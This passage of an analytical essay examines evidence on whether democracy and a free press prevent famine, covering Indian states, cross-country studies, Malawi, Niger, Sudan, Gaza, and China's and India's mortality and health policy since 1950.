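Besley and Burgess tested the model using data from India's sixteen main states for 1958 to 1992. They looked at how much grain states distributed through ration shops when food production fell, and how much they spent on calamity relief when floods damaged crops. They controlled for each state's usual level of relief and for changes that affected the whole country in a given year.

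Both responses were stronger where newspaper circulation was higher. When grain output fell by 10 per cent, a state with median circulation distributed 1 per cent more food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed 2.28 per cent more. The extra food was small compared with the loss. The average state grew 218 kilos of grain per person and distributed 20, so a 10 per cent fall meant a loss of about 22 kilos per person. Ration shops replaced roughly 200 grams of that in the state with median circulation and 450 grams in the state at the 75th percentile. Many of these harvests were not bad enough to threaten famine, and private traders could make up some of the difference.

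States with more newspaper readers also provided more relief in general. According to the article's text, 1 per cent more circulation went with 2.4 per cent more food distribution and 5.5 per cent more relief spending. But its tables imply that, at the sample averages, 10 per cent more circulation went with about 2.6 per cent more food distribution and 6.9 per cent more relief spending, so the text probably should have said 10 per cent instead of 1.

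Besley and Burgess then divided the papers by language. English and Hindi papers circulate across much of India, while papers in other languages mostly serve a single state. Only the circulation of these other papers was associated with a stronger government response to bad harvests and floods. They explain this by saying that local papers report local disasters and that the people at risk can read them. But Hindi papers are the local press in Bihar, Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh and Rajasthan, where they made up most of the copies sold. If local reporting were the whole explanation, Hindi papers should have made a difference in those states.

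The evidence on elections is more mixed. States spent more in response to floods when turnout had been higher at the previous election, but the corresponding result for food distribution is too weak to distinguish from chance. States responded more strongly to bad harvests and, less certainly, to floods when Congress and its main rival were more closely matched. They also distributed about 2.5 kilos more grain per person, an eighth of the average amount, in election years and the years before them. But they did not respond more strongly to bad harvests in those years, so politicians seem to have handed out grain when they needed votes, whether or not the harvest had failed.

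It is harder to show that newspapers caused any of this. Allowing for each state's usual level of relief removes permanent differences in how much states spend, but not in how strongly they react to a disaster. Kerala's schools, unions or strong left-wing parties, for example, may have produced both avid newspaper readers and a responsive government.

To deal with this problem, Besley and Burgess used newspaper ownership as an instrument, meaning something that affects relief only through circulation. Circulation was lower where political parties owned more of the titles, perhaps because readers trusted those papers less. When they used only the differences in circulation that ownership could explain, the link between newspapers and relief remained and was mostly larger. However, a state where parties own many newspapers may also have unusual politics, which could affect relief directly.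 The instruments passed a statistical check, but it shows only that the different types of ownership give consistent answers.

The study measures what governments distributed and spent, not deaths. Some of the money may not have reached the victims. Ration shops sell their grain, so they do little for a labourer who has lost his wages, and calamity relief includes repairs to property, which the poorest do not own. The study is good evidence that Indian states with more newspaper readers did more after a disaster. It cannot show how many lives this saved, or what would have happened without elections, since every state held them.

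### When a government may rationally do nothing

In Besley and Burgess's model, relief wins votes and loses none, but in practice somebody has to bear the cost. If the government buys grain at home, prices rise for people who are not starving. Cheap imports lower farmers' incomes, and taxes fund the wages on public works. *Famine mortality, rational political inactivity, and international food aid* (Plümper and Neumayer, 2009) argues that any government, elected or not, weighs the support it would lose by acting against the support it would lose by doing nothing.

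Suppose a drought ruins 3 per cent of voters, and another 5 per cent would turn against a government that abandoned them. Inaction would lose the government 8 per cent of voters. If the cost of relief would alienate 10 per cent, a government that cares only about votes will let people starve. If the drought ruins 12 per cent of voters, inaction would lose it 17 per cent, and relief becomes the better choice even if it is somewhat more expensive. By this reasoning, a democracy is most likely to neglect a small famine. But relief is usually cheap. If it costs about 1.5 per cent of national income, as Daniel estimated, few taxpayers would change their vote over it, so inaction should be uncommon unless the victims are few or unpopular.

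Plümper and Neumayer explain the difference between democracies and autocracies with selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. This coalition may be a few thousand officers and officials in a military dictatorship, and is about half the voters in a democracy.

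The size of the winning coalition affects how a leader uses resources. A ruler with 100,000 tonnes of grain and a coalition of 10,000 people can give each of them 10 tonnes. With a coalition of 10 million, each would get only 10 kilos, so the leader does better to provide something that helps everyone at risk, such as general famine relief. Members of an elite rarely starve, but they may own farms and shops in the stricken region. An autocrat can compensate them for their losses and let everyone else there go hungry.

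Foreign food aid makes relief politically easier for both kinds of government, because local taxpayers and consumers don't have to pay for it. But a ruler with a small coalition still has a reason to divert the aid.

Plümper and Neumayer illustrate this with North Korea, where floods, droughts and bad farm policy led to severe food shortages from 1995. The government was slow to ask for help, and then prevented aid workers from monitoring where the food went. Much of it went to officials and the army, while whole regions that mattered little to the regime's survival received none. Several relief organisations left in protest. By one estimate, 600,000 to one million people died between 1995 and 2000, or about 3 to 5 per cent of the population. Other estimates go as high as 3.5 million. In December 2005 the government refused further food aid. When it let the World Food Programme return the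 next year, the agency planned to feed 1.9 million people, down from 6.5 million.

In Bihar in 1967, by contrast, India's government accepted large amounts of American grain and let foreign staff help distribute it. The comparison fits the theory well, but North Korea is an extreme dictatorship, so its case is weak evidence about ordinary ones.

### A test on 130 countries

An earlier version of the article, Plümper and Neumayer (2007), gives the statistical test in full. Plümper and Neumayer tried to explain the number of famine deaths per year in each of 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. Most of the death figures come from EM-DAT, an international disaster database. They measured democracy both by Freedom House's seven-point scale of political rights and by the Polity project's 21-point scale.

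The coefficient on political rights is −0.77, which means that each step up the scale multiplies expected deaths by e^−0.77, or 0.46, a cut of 54 per cent if nothing else changes. The coefficient on the Polity scale is −0.15, which implies a cut of 14 per cent per point. Food aid also did more good in democracies, where the coefficient on food aid multiplied by the share of the population affected is −0.19, compared with −0.05 in autocracies. When 16 per cent of a population is affected, the model predicts that a moderate amount of aid prevents almost all deaths in a democracy, while an autocracy needs much more.

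Income and war also have large effects. An extra 100 dollars of annual income per head cuts expected deaths by 46 per cent, nearly as much as one step in political rights. Each step on a four-level scale of civil war multiplies expected deaths by 4.7. Poor and war-torn countries are less likely to be democracies, so the estimated benefit of democracy depends on how well the model separates these influences. In a simpler version of the model, the Polity measure is no longer statistically significant.

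The main weakness of the cross-country comparison is that it includes few famines. Among some 2,400 country-years (one country in one year), only 35 had recorded famine deaths, and in 23 of those fewer than 1,000 people died. North Korea is left out because other data on it are lacking. Nine of the 35 deadly famines, or 26 per cent, happened in democracies, which made up slightly less than a third of the countries. Before any adjustment for income or war, democracies therefore had deadly famines almost in proportion to their share of the countries.

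The average famine killed about 43,000 people in democracies and 82,000 in autocracies. But the 1974 Bangladesh famine accounts for 1.5 million of the roughly 2.1 million deaths in autocracies. Without it, the autocratic average falls to about 25,000. The democratic average also depends heavily on one case, Sudan in 1988, where an estimated 250,000 people died under an elected government.

Bangladesh is also hard to classify. It held a contested parliamentary election in March 1973, and its leader, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, introduced one-party rule only in early 1975. If researchers counted it as a democracy in 1974, the average death toll would be about 190,000 in democracies and 25,000 in autocracies. The full model controls for other factors, but a result based on 35 famines is sensitive to decisions like this.

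Plümper and Neumayer tested whether errors in the death counts might affect their results. They ran the model 1,000 times, each time changing about 15 per cent of the counts by up to half, and the coefficient on political rights stayed between −0.64 and −0.89. Estimates of famine deaths often differ by far more than this test allowed.

Later work by the economist Francesco Burchi also supports Sen. In *Institutions, Famine and Inequality*, Tridico and Burchi find that democracy matters for preventing famine but not for reducing income inequality, a result similar to Sen's contrast between famine and endemic hunger. Sutter (2011), in *State legitimacy and famines in Sub-Saharan Africa*, reports that Burchi then found fewer famine deaths in democracies across a large sample of poor and middle-income countries. Deaths were also lower under less corrupt and more effective governments, among both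 democracies and autocracies. But Burchi took most of the death figures from EM-DAT too, so his findings are not fully independent confirmation.

### Malawi, 2002

The political scientist Olivier Rubin is the most persistent critic of the statistical case for Sen. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin 2008) examines a country that seemed to meet Sen's conditions. Malawi had held multiparty elections since 1994. In 1999 it re-elected its president in a vote that international observers judged free and fair, with reported turnout of 94 per cent. It also had a lively private press, though the government controlled the only national radio stations and 43 per cent of people in one survey said they never got news from newspapers.

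Floods in early 2001 cut Malawi's maize harvest by about 30 per cent. Maize, which provides more than 60 per cent of the calories Malawians eat, rose in price by 340 per cent. People ate boiled green bananas and flour mixed with sawdust, and farmers slept in their fields with knives and arrows to guard their crops.

Estimates of the deaths range from 300 to 85,000. The lowest, 300 to 500, comes from a 2004 article co-written by Stephen Devereux, who had earlier suggested 1,000 to 3,000. A later study by Devereux and Zoltan Tiba surveyed a sample of households and villages about deaths from hunger, and applying those rates to the whole country gives 46,000 to 85,000. These are deaths that relatives and neighbours attributed to hunger, not excess deaths. In some of the worst-hit communities, surveyors found 1.9 deaths per 10,000 people a day, about three times the normal rate. Rubin concludes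 that the excess deaths were in the thousands.

The government did not hide the famine, which is how Sen expects elected politicians to behave. The agriculture minister told foreign donors in August 2001 that a food crisis was coming and asked for help. The following February, the vice-president described babies dying on their mothers' backs in queues for maize. A former deputy agriculture minister expressed fear that voters would punish the government at the next election.

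Rubin blames the famine mainly on Malawi's dependence on foreign aid, which paid for more than 40 per cent of the budget. Donors had advised the government to reduce its grain reserve from 175,000 tonnes to 60,000, partly to repay debt, and officials then sold all of it. In response to this and other scandals, the International Monetary Fund withheld 47 million dollars, and Denmark suspended 87 million that it had promised over four years.

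False harvest figures also delayed the response, as they had in China. Malawi's government and the American aid agency USAID were both encouraging farmers to grow cassava, and the agriculture ministry reported far more of it than existed. FEWS NET, an early warning network funded by USAID, repeated the figures and maintained as late as January 2002 that Malawi had a food surplus. Cassava prices had risen along with maize prices, which should have made analysts suspicious. Donors relied on the figures even though Malawi's press was free to question them.

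Rubin compares 2002 with 1992, when Malawi was still a dictatorship. The maize harvest fell by about 60 per cent in 1992, twice as much as in 2002, yet there was no famine. Malawi imported 347,000 tonnes of maize in 1992 and 10,000 in 2002, and it received almost five times as much food aid in 1992. Rubin attributes the difference mainly to the donors, who also responded faster in 1992.

Brookings, in *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa*, argues nearly the opposite, that officials caused the famine by hoarding grain until ordinary people could not afford it. There is evidence for both accounts. Politically connected people profited from the reserve, and the threat of an election did not stop them. But even an honest government would have needed money from donors, who were not accountable to Malawian voters.

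### Niger, 2005, and Rubin's wider argument

Drought and locusts damaged Niger's 2004 harvest. President Mamadou Tandja, re-elected that December, denied in 2005 that there was a famine and told the BBC that "the people of Niger look well-fed". The next presidential election was more than four years away. Foreign television reports did much to bring in aid that summer. So the information channel worked, but the pressure came mostly from abroad. This makes Niger a better counterexample to the incentive channel than Malawi, where ministers did try to act. The number of deaths in Niger is also disputed.

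Rubin developed these cases, along with Bihar, into a general critique in 2009. Kofmel (2009), a blogger sceptical of democracy, quotes the central passage. In it, Rubin suggests that an authoritarian government might mobilise relief faster, because an elected one may have to bargain with other parties and pay for their support with money meant for victims. Rubin concludes, "Theoretically, therefore, the democracy hypothesis is not convincing." That is too strong, because Rubin gives a reason why democracies might sometimes be slow, but not why they would be slower on average than governments that need not answer to anyone. Rubin's statistical evidence is a more serious challenge to the hypothesis. According to Sutter, Rubin tried various models and measures and found no robust link between a country's political system and whether it had a famine.

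Rubin and Burchi are partly answering different questions. A political system might do little to prevent famines but still reduce how many people die in them, as Plümper and Neumayer's theory predicts.

The famine scholar Alex de Waal takes a middle position in *Democratic Political Process and the Fight Against Famine* (2000). He argues that elections help only where political coalitions have made freedom from famine something citizens can demand, an arrangement he calls an "anti-famine political contract". Rubin thinks Malawi had such a contract, since its politicians talked constantly about food, but that the state was too weak to honour it.

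### Counting famines in Africa

Raffael Hueberli, a graduate student at Tufts University, counted famines across Africa since independence in the World Peace Foundation's *Democracy’s Famine Prevention Record in Post-Colonial Africa* (2025). Of 22 famines, 13 occurred in closed autocracies, which hold no meaningful elections, and 8 in electoral autocracies, where elections are not free. None occurred in a liberal democracy, and one occurred in an electoral democracy, in north-eastern Nigeria in 2016 during the Boko Haram insurgency.

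| Count | Countries and years | Famines | In democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plümper and Neumayer | 130 developing countries, 1972–2000 | 35 | 9 (26 per cent) |
| Sutter | 36 African countries, 1980–2005 | 126 | 32 (25 per cent) |
| Hueberli | 54 African countries since independence | 22 | 1 (5 per cent) |

The counts differ so much because the researchers define famine and democracy differently. Hueberli counts only one famine in a democracy, leaving out Malawi in 2002 and Sudan in 1988. Sutter uses a broad definition of famine and relies on Polity to identify democracies. The resulting list of famines in democracies includes Botswana in 1982, which Drèze and Sen consider a model of famine prevention; South Africa in 1986, when the black majority could not vote for the national parliament; and Somalia in 1992, which had no functioning government. Sutter considers counts of famines more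 reliable than counts of famine deaths, but this list shows that they can be just as doubtful.

Hueberli's count would mean more if we knew what share of Africa's roughly 2,500 country-years were democratic. If the share was 10 per cent, there would be about a one in three chance that at most one of the 22 famines would occur in a democracy, even if democracy had no effect. If it was 20 per cent, the chance would be about one in twenty. Most African governments were autocratic for most of this period, but that leaves open whether the result is quite impressive or unremarkable.

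War complicates the count further, since 17 of the 22 famines happened during conflicts. Wars destroy crops, block roads and bring dictators to power, so they can produce a correlation between autocracy and famine even if the type of government makes no difference to relief. Controlling for war, as Plümper and Neumayer do, may instead understate the effect of democracy. If democracies prevent famine partly by having fewer civil wars, the control removes that part of the effect from the estimate.

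De Waal's *Famine in the Dark* (World Peace Foundation, 2025) examines censorship instead of elections, comparing famines with a freedom-of-expression score that runs from 0 to 1. Very few famines have struck countries with above-average scores. In the group of countries that critics of Sen have studied most, the 1988 famine in southern Sudan was the only one at a score of 0.5 or higher that killed 100,000 people or more. Censorship may help cause famines, but governments also censor the press because they are fighting a war or starving a region, in which case the famine and the censorship have a common cause.

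Almost all of de Waal's remaining exceptions fall into two groups. In some, such as Somalia, the state had collapsed or could do very little. In the others, the famine struck a minority that the government or its army was targeting, as in southern Sudan, Tigray in Ethiopia and, in de Waal's view, Gaza.

### Sudan and Gaza, 2024 to 2026

Famine now has an official definition, which reduces disagreement over what counts. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership of UN agencies, governments and charities, classifies an area as in famine when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, about 30 per cent of children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people per 10,000 die each day from hunger, or from hunger combined with disease. By this standard, a famine can occur in a single camp or town.

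In August 2024 the IPC's review committee found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan's Darfur region. By December it had found famine in five areas of the country. In November 2025 it added the besieged town of Kadugli and the city of El Fasher, which the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, had just captured after a siege of about 18 months. The group has been fighting the army for control of Sudan since April 2023, and neither side was elected.

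Sudan is still at risk of famine. In May 2026, the World Food Programme's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) reported that nearly 19.5 million Sudanese, two in every five people, faced crisis levels of hunger or worse. In October, an IPC alert, *SUDAN* (2026), reported critical levels of malnutrition across much of Darfur. By then a drought affected about half the country, according to a World Health Organization release carried by allAfrica (2026). The International Rescue Committee's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* reported that child malnutrition in two camps in South Darfur was already above the famine threshold.

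Sudan fits Sen's argument, since it has neither elections nor a free press. It also shows that information alone can do little. The IPC has published warnings for more than two years, in far more detail than any newspaper could have given China's leaders in 1959. The army-backed government responded in December 2024 by withdrawing from the IPC system. Neither side in the war loses power if civilians starve, and a side that besieges a city may gain from it.

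Gaza is harder to reconcile with Sen's claim. In August 2025 the IPC found famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City. Israel controlled what food could enter the territory and had let in almost none from early March to mid-May. Israel has competitive elections and newspapers that criticise the government. The government rejected the finding, saying it had allowed in enough food, and blamed Hamas and the UN for failures of distribution. More food arrived after a ceasefire in October 2025, and in December the IPC found that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

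Gazans cannot vote in Israeli elections, and Hamas, which governed the territory, has not faced a parliamentary election since 2006. A defender of Sen could therefore exclude Gaza, like colonial Bengal, because the government that controlled the food did not answer to the people who needed it. That reading is fair, but it narrows Sen's claim: elections protect the people who vote in them and anyone else those voters care about, and in wartime voters may care little about people on the other side. Plümper and Neumayer's theory predicts this, because a government gains no support by feeding a population it is fighting and may lose some.

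The same reasoning applies in a milder form to north-eastern Nigeria in 2016. People there could vote, but Hueberli describes them as politically marginal, with little influence over the federal government.

People who depend on foreign aid cannot vote out the politicians abroad who decide whether to provide it, as was also the case in Malawi. In early 2025 the United States froze much of its foreign aid, and that February the World Peace Foundation found the website of FEWS NET, the early warning network that had misjudged Malawi, "currently unavailable". In October 2026 the IPC listed inadequate funding among the causes of the growing risk of famine in Sudan.

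## Death rates, nutrition and food supply in the two countries since 1950

Most deaths from poverty happen in ordinary years, so a count of famines leaves them out. Drèze and Sen estimated the number of such deaths in India in the 1980s and concluded that about every eight years, more people died this way than had died in the Chinese famine. The calculation is simple, but the result depends on which death rates are used and on the choice to compare India with China.

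### The extra-deaths calculation

In 1986, India's death rate was about 12 per thousand and China's about 7. At China's rate, India, with a population of 781 million, would have had 3.9 million fewer deaths a year. Drèze and Sen compared this with 29.5 million deaths in China's famine, the highest estimate they had. At that rate, India's extra deaths would equal the famine's toll in about seven and a half years, or about six using the demographer Peng Xizhe's estimate of 23 million.

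The 3.9 million deaths are from all causes. Undernourishment contributed to many of them, but so did infections that a vaccine, clean water or a nearby nurse would have prevented.

This method has an obvious weakness. It ignores age structure, and an older population has more deaths even when its people are healthier. China's official death rate was about 7.8 per thousand in 2024, while the UN puts India's at about 6.6 for 2023. By the same method, India would now be losing well over a million fewer people a year than it would at the Chinese rate. That is absurd, since Indians live about six years less on average. China's death rate is higher because it has many more old people.

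Both populations were young in 1986, so the distortion was smaller then. Counting only young children avoids most of it. Drèze and Sen cite UNICEF figures showing that 154 of every thousand Indian children died before the age of five, compared with 47 in China. India had about 25 million births a year, so at the Chinese rate about 2.7 million fewer children would have died each year. Over 11 years, that difference equals the famine's toll, even without counting older children or adults.

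The Chinese death rate is also too low, because registers still missed some deaths in the 1980s. The same chapter of Drèze and Sen's book includes Judith Banister's adjusted rate of 8.0 for 1984, which lowers the estimate of extra deaths to 3.1 million a year. This adjustment matters less than the uncertainty about the famine itself.

| Assumption | Extra deaths in India per year | Years to equal the famine |
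|---|---|---|
| Drèze and Sen's figures | 3.9 million | 7.6 |
| Famine toll of 15 million | 3.9 million | 3.8 |
| Famine toll of 45 million | 3.9 million | 11.5 |
| Chinese death rate of 8.0 | 3.1 million | 9.4 |
| Children under five only | 2.7 million | 11 |
| Average low-income country as the baseline | none | never |

The result in the last row depends heavily on the baseline. According to Reddy, in *Death in China*, life expectancy in 1980 was 67 in China and 54 in India, but the average for low-income countries was only 52. India had no extra deaths compared with a typical poor country. Demographers measure famine deaths against the same country's recent past, and by that standard India had no extra deaths either, because its death rate was falling. The gap with China also grew gradually. In 1962 life expectancy was 54 in China and 45 in India, so the 1986 toll cannot be projected back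 to independence.

Drèze and Sen are estimating how many lives a poor country could have saved with better policies, so an exceptional country is a reasonable benchmark. But India also had a benchmark of its own in Kerala, which had the same constitution and press freedom as the rest of the country. Kerala was one of the poorer states, yet life expectancy there was 66 in 1976–80, compared with 52 in India as a whole. About 71 per cent of its women could read in 1981, compared with 26 per cent across India and 56 per cent in China a few years later. The state sold subsidised grain in villages as well as towns and ran extensive health services, often in response to organised political demands.

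Some researchers have doubted that people in Kerala were healthier than other Indians, because they ate few calories and reported more illness. Drèze and Sen reply that Americans report even more illness than people in Kerala, which suggests that educated people are more likely to recognise and report disease. Severe undernutrition affected 1.5 per cent of young children in Kerala in 1982 and 6.1 per cent in India as a whole. Kerala's record makes it hard to blame democracy for the extra deaths elsewhere in India, but it also means that elections alone did not prevent them.

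### How China cut its death rate under Mao

China became healthier long before it became rich. Its grain output per head averaged 301 kilos in 1955–57 and 305 kilos in 1975–77. A 1988 World Bank report put annual growth in income per head since 1965 at 5.1 per cent in China and 1.8 per cent in India, a gap that might explain the difference in health if the rates were right. Drèze and Sen checked them by working backwards from the report's 1986 incomes of 300 dollars in China and 290 in India. This gave China an income of 106 dollars in 1965, about half of India's that year and less than the 1986 income of Ethiopia, the poorest country in the report. No other estimate shows anything like this, and another World Bank publication implied that the two economies had grown at nearly the same rate.

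They also estimated that China would have had to grow 5 to 10 percentage points faster every year for 25 years to reach its 1985 child death rate if it had relied on income as much as the average country did. The estimate is rough because it attributes most or all of what income cannot explain to public policy, but no plausible growth rate would have closed the gap.

In 1949 China had only about 40,000 doctors, most of them in cities, for nearly 540 million people, according to *The political economy of healthcare reform in China*. But infectious diseases caused more than half of all deaths, and many of these diseases were cheap to prevent. Health workers vaccinated more than 512 million people against smallpox between 1950 and 1952 (Hipgrave 2011, *Communicable disease control in China*). The government also retrained up to 750,000 traditional midwives, which sharply reduced the tetanus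 that had killed as many as one newborn in twenty. About twice a year, villagers spent a week or so building latrines, protecting wells and killing flies and rats.

These campaigns depended more on obedience than on information from villagers, because officials already knew that vaccines and latrines worked. The same obedience did harm when the central government was wrong. In the late 1950s it told people to exterminate sparrows along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. Hipgrave writes that locusts then multiplied and damaged the harvests, contributing to the famine.

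Treatment reached the villages later. Until well into the 1960s, most rural people who fell ill could turn only to herbalists and other traditional healers. During the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao launched in 1966, villages began to employ "barefoot doctors", local people with one to six months of medical training. They gave basic treatment, taught hygiene and sent serious cases to the commune clinic or the county hospital. Their number peaked at about 1.8 million in 1977. Each production brigade, a unit of one or two thousand villagers, paid for its barefoot doctors from its collective income through a cooperative medical scheme.

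Child mortality fell from 117 to 70 per thousand births between 1969 and 1978. It had already been falling, so the barefoot doctors were not the only cause. Liu (2021) used county histories to compare places with larger and smaller barefoot doctor programmes, and found that newborn deaths fell more where people had greater access to the doctors. One reason may be that mothers breastfed for longer.

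Schools may have mattered as much as clinics. *An exploration of China's mortality decline under Mao* (Babiarz and colleagues, 2015) assembled provincial data for 1950 to 1980 from public health archives, yearbooks and a national fertility survey. Rising school enrolment and public health campaigns were together associated with 55 to 70 per cent of the fall in infant and under-five deaths. The paper describes this work as exploratory. A province with a capable government might have opened schools and also done other useful things that nobody recorded, and the effects of those things would then be attributed to schools. But the finding agrees with the experience of Kerala, and education could plausibly have made health campaigns more effective, since more people could read a poster about boiling water.

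Food distribution also helped. City residents received rations, and after the famine, village production teams gave each member a basic share of the harvest as well as grain earned by work. Output per head hardly changed, so this could not make the average person better fed, but it did protect the families who could do the least work.

China did all this without opposition parties or a free press to demand it. Hipgrave traces the barefoot doctors partly to the party's egalitarian ideology and partly to Mao's belief that the Ministry of Health was neglecting the peasants, on whom his position depended. Good care for villagers therefore depended on the leadership's continued support.

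### The collapse of rural health insurance

From 1979 the Chinese government let households farm their own plots and keep or sell what they grew beyond a quota. By 1986 the value of farm output had doubled. The number of rural people below an official poverty line of 200 yuan a year fell from 200 million to 70 million.

The reform also removed the money that paid for rural medicine, because once families kept their own harvests, brigades had no collective income to fund a clinic. About 90 per cent of brigades had a cooperative medical scheme in 1977 and about 34 per cent in 1985. Hipgrave gives 9.5 per cent for 1986, and Drèze and Sen quote a health ministry figure of 5 per cent of villages. All the sources agree that rural insurance had almost disappeared within a decade. Many barefoot doctors went back to farming, which now paid better. Others went into private practice and lived on fees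 and drug sales, which gave them an incentive to overprescribe but none to do preventive work such as inspecting latrines. China's statistical yearbook stopped publishing the number of barefoot doctors after it had fallen for several years.

Drèze and Sen thought the collapse might already have raised mortality. The official death rate rose from 6.2 per thousand in 1979 to 7.1 in 1983 before falling to about 6.7. Better registration and an ageing population may explain part of the rise. But Banister's life expectancy figures, which allow for both, also fell slightly, from 65.1 years in 1978 to 64.6 in 1984.

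In those figures, however, only female life expectancy fell, while male life expectancy rose a little. Infant mortality among girls rose from 38 to 67 per thousand between 1978 and 1984, while among boys it fell from 37 to 34. The government had begun to limit most couples to one child in 1979, and some parents who wanted a son killed or neglected their daughters. Others hid their daughters from the registrars, which would make the estimated deaths too high. The loss of village clinics should have harmed boys as well, so the apparent fall in life expectancy is better evidence of the effects of the population policy than of the effects of ending insurance.

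The evidence for a slowdown is stronger. Reddy found that life expectancy in China's provinces improved more slowly in the 1980s than in either the 1970s or the 1990s, and that almost all the other countries in the comparison had taken much less time to make the gains China made in 1980–2000. By contrast, Whyte and Sun (2010), in *The Impact of China's Market Reforms on the Health of Chinese Citizens*, treat it as a puzzle that health did not deteriorate when insurance disappeared and medical charges soared. Life tables based on later censuses give a life expectancy of 67.3 years for 1982–90 and 69.6 for 1990–2000. Higher incomes and better food probably made up for much of what people lost in medical care, and child vaccination continued.

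The burden fell mainly on the countryside. Patients' own payments made up about 20 per cent of China's health spending in 1979 and nearly 60 per cent in 2000. The demographer Cai Yong estimated that the gap in life expectancy between town and country widened from 3.5 to 5.5 years during the 1990s.

### A quarter of a century to correct the mistake

In 2003 the government introduced a rural health insurance programme, the New Cooperative Medical Scheme. It operated in 11 per cent of counties in the first year and 95 per cent by 2008, when it covered about 800 million people (Gruber, Lin and Yi, *The Largest Insurance Expansion in History*, 2023). It paid mainly for hospital treatment. In the early years a patient paid the first 200 to 500 yuan of a hospital bill and 30 to 50 per cent of the rest, up to a limit. Even this partial cover could matter, because Chinese hospitals demanded a deposit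 before admitting anyone, even to the emergency department, and discharged patients whose deposits ran out.

Only people with rural registration could join the scheme, and Gruber and colleagues used this rule to estimate its effect on deaths. If the scheme worked, death rates should have fallen more in a county where 90 per cent of people qualified than in one where 20 per cent did. They compared changes in death rates in more and less rural counties as the scheme spread, which allowed for the possibility that death rates in counties that joined early were already following a different trend. They estimate that by 2010 the scheme had cut mortality by 12 per cent, saving more than a million lives a year and accounting for 78 per cent of the rise in China's life expectancy since 2003.

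The true effect could be much smaller. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 22.7 per cent, or from 200,000 to nearly 3 million lives, given China's roughly 9.5 million deaths in 2010. Average incomes also roughly doubled in those seven years, so it would be surprising if insurance explained almost four-fifths of the gain. An earlier study of 72 counties, summarised in Stanford APARC's *Mortality declines in rural China yet no clear link to universal health*, found that adult deaths had fallen, but with no clear link to the scheme. Gruber and colleagues object that such studies compared counties by when they joined, and that the counties that joined early were more rural and richer. That objection is fair, and the scheme probably did save lives, but a million a year is only one of several disputed estimates.

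Sen has pointed out that China took about 25 years to correct the mistake it had made in 1979. This was a second feedback failure, much slower than the famine and harder to see. Villagers noticed at once that they had to pay for their treatment. National health surveys in the 1990s recorded how few of them were insured, and in 1997 the party leadership called for reviving cooperative medical schemes. The leaders therefore knew about the problem by then at the latest, but they expected villagers and poor local governments to fund the schemes. Little happened until the central government began to contribute, partly in response to the SARS epidemic of 2003.

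The famine lasted three years because the leadership refused to hear about the effects of its policy. The government took much longer to restore rural health care, largely because the people who suffered from its loss could not threaten anyone in power. If the new scheme saved even 200,000 lives a year, a delay of a few years in introducing it led to as many deaths as a large famine in most other countries.

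A democracy would not necessarily have acted faster. India had elections and newspapers but had never insured its villagers. It began a national hospital insurance programme for poor families only in 2008, and replaced it with a much larger one in 2018. In Thailand, a party won the January 2001 election after promising treatment for 30 baht a visit, less than a dollar, and extended the scheme across the country by the following year. Electoral incentives can therefore lead governments to address slow harms when a party campaigns on them, but India's parties long chose other issues.

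### Why China has had no famine since 1961

China's famine ended before the harvest recovered. Grain output per head in 1961 was still 28 per cent below its 1956–57 level, which it did not reach again until the later 1960s. Yet by 1962 the official death rate was about 10 per thousand, slightly lower than before the Great Leap Forward.

China's government cut its gross procurement of grain from 39.7 per cent of the harvest in 1959 to about 24 per cent in 1962. Imports of several million tonnes a year, mostly wheat from Canada and Australia, fed the coastal cities, which would otherwise have taken that grain from the villages. The government also returned private plots to households, allowed rural markets to reopen and reduced the size of the collectives.

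Lower procurement protected villages even when officials misjudged the harvest. In the earlier two-region example, the fertile region needed 100 units of grain. Planners expected a harvest of 200 and set a quota of 100, but the harvest was 170, so the region kept only 70. A quota of 60 would have left it with 110. In general, if the state takes m units less than the expected surplus, the region has enough as long as planners overestimate its harvest by no more than m. The government only had to be willing to take less, even if reports were untruthful, and leaders who remembered 1960 had a strong reason to accept that.

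During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, the press was at least as tightly controlled as during the Leap, and officials had good reason to fear reporting bad news, but China had no famine. This is compatible with Sen's argument, but it shows that a government can avoid famine for decades without reliable news of shortages or political pressure to prevent them, provided it leaves enough food in the villages.

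Household farming widened the margin of safety against famine. The state raised the prices it paid for grain in 1979, gradually reduced compulsory deliveries, opened the grain market fully in 2004 and abolished the agricultural tax in 2006. About 300 million people with rural registration now work outside farming, many of them in distant cities, and their wages can buy food even when crops fail at home. When grain is scarce in one county, the higher price alerts traders, who send more there without waiting for an official to admit that the harvest was bad.

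China grew more than 700 million tonnes of grain in 2024, about 500 kilos per person, and much of it went to animal feed. In a bad year people could eat less meat and still have enough calories. China also imports over 100 million tonnes of soybeans a year, mainly for feed and cooking oil.

Grain reserves depend more on honest reporting than any other part of the food system does. China's stocks are among the largest in the world, but they are useful only if the grain is actually in the warehouses. In 1998, before a visit by the prime minister, Zhu Rongji, officials in Nanling county, Anhui, filled a nearly empty state granary with grain trucked in from elsewhere. Zhu left satisfied. The journalists Chen Guidi and Wu Chuntao later exposed the deception in a book that the authorities banned.

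China's Food Security Law, which took effect on 1 June 2024, covers farmland, seeds, reserves and emergencies. It makes provincial governments responsible for food security in their areas. Local departments must promptly report abnormal movements in the grain market to their own government and to the department above them. The law also forbids anyone to fabricate or spread false information about food security. This ban may prevent panic, but because officials decide what is false, it may also deter a resident from saying publicly that the local granary is empty. The law gives the central government few new ways to find out when officials have failed to report.

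Of these protections, only reserves and emergency measures rely heavily on what officials tell their superiors. To plan imports, leaders need to know roughly how short of food the country is, which they can learn from prices in the cities. Lower procurement, higher incomes and open markets make official reports less important. China has therefore become much safer from famine mainly by reducing the damage false information can do, and much less by making information more truthful. This protection would weaken if the government again closed the markets and sharply raised procurement, as it did during the Great Leap Forward.

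### The two countries now

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy, 2023 (UN Population Division) | 78 | 72 |
| Deaths before age five per thousand births, 2023 (UN agencies) | 6 | 28 |
| Young children too short for their age (stunting) | about 5 per cent | 35.5 per cent in 2019–21 |
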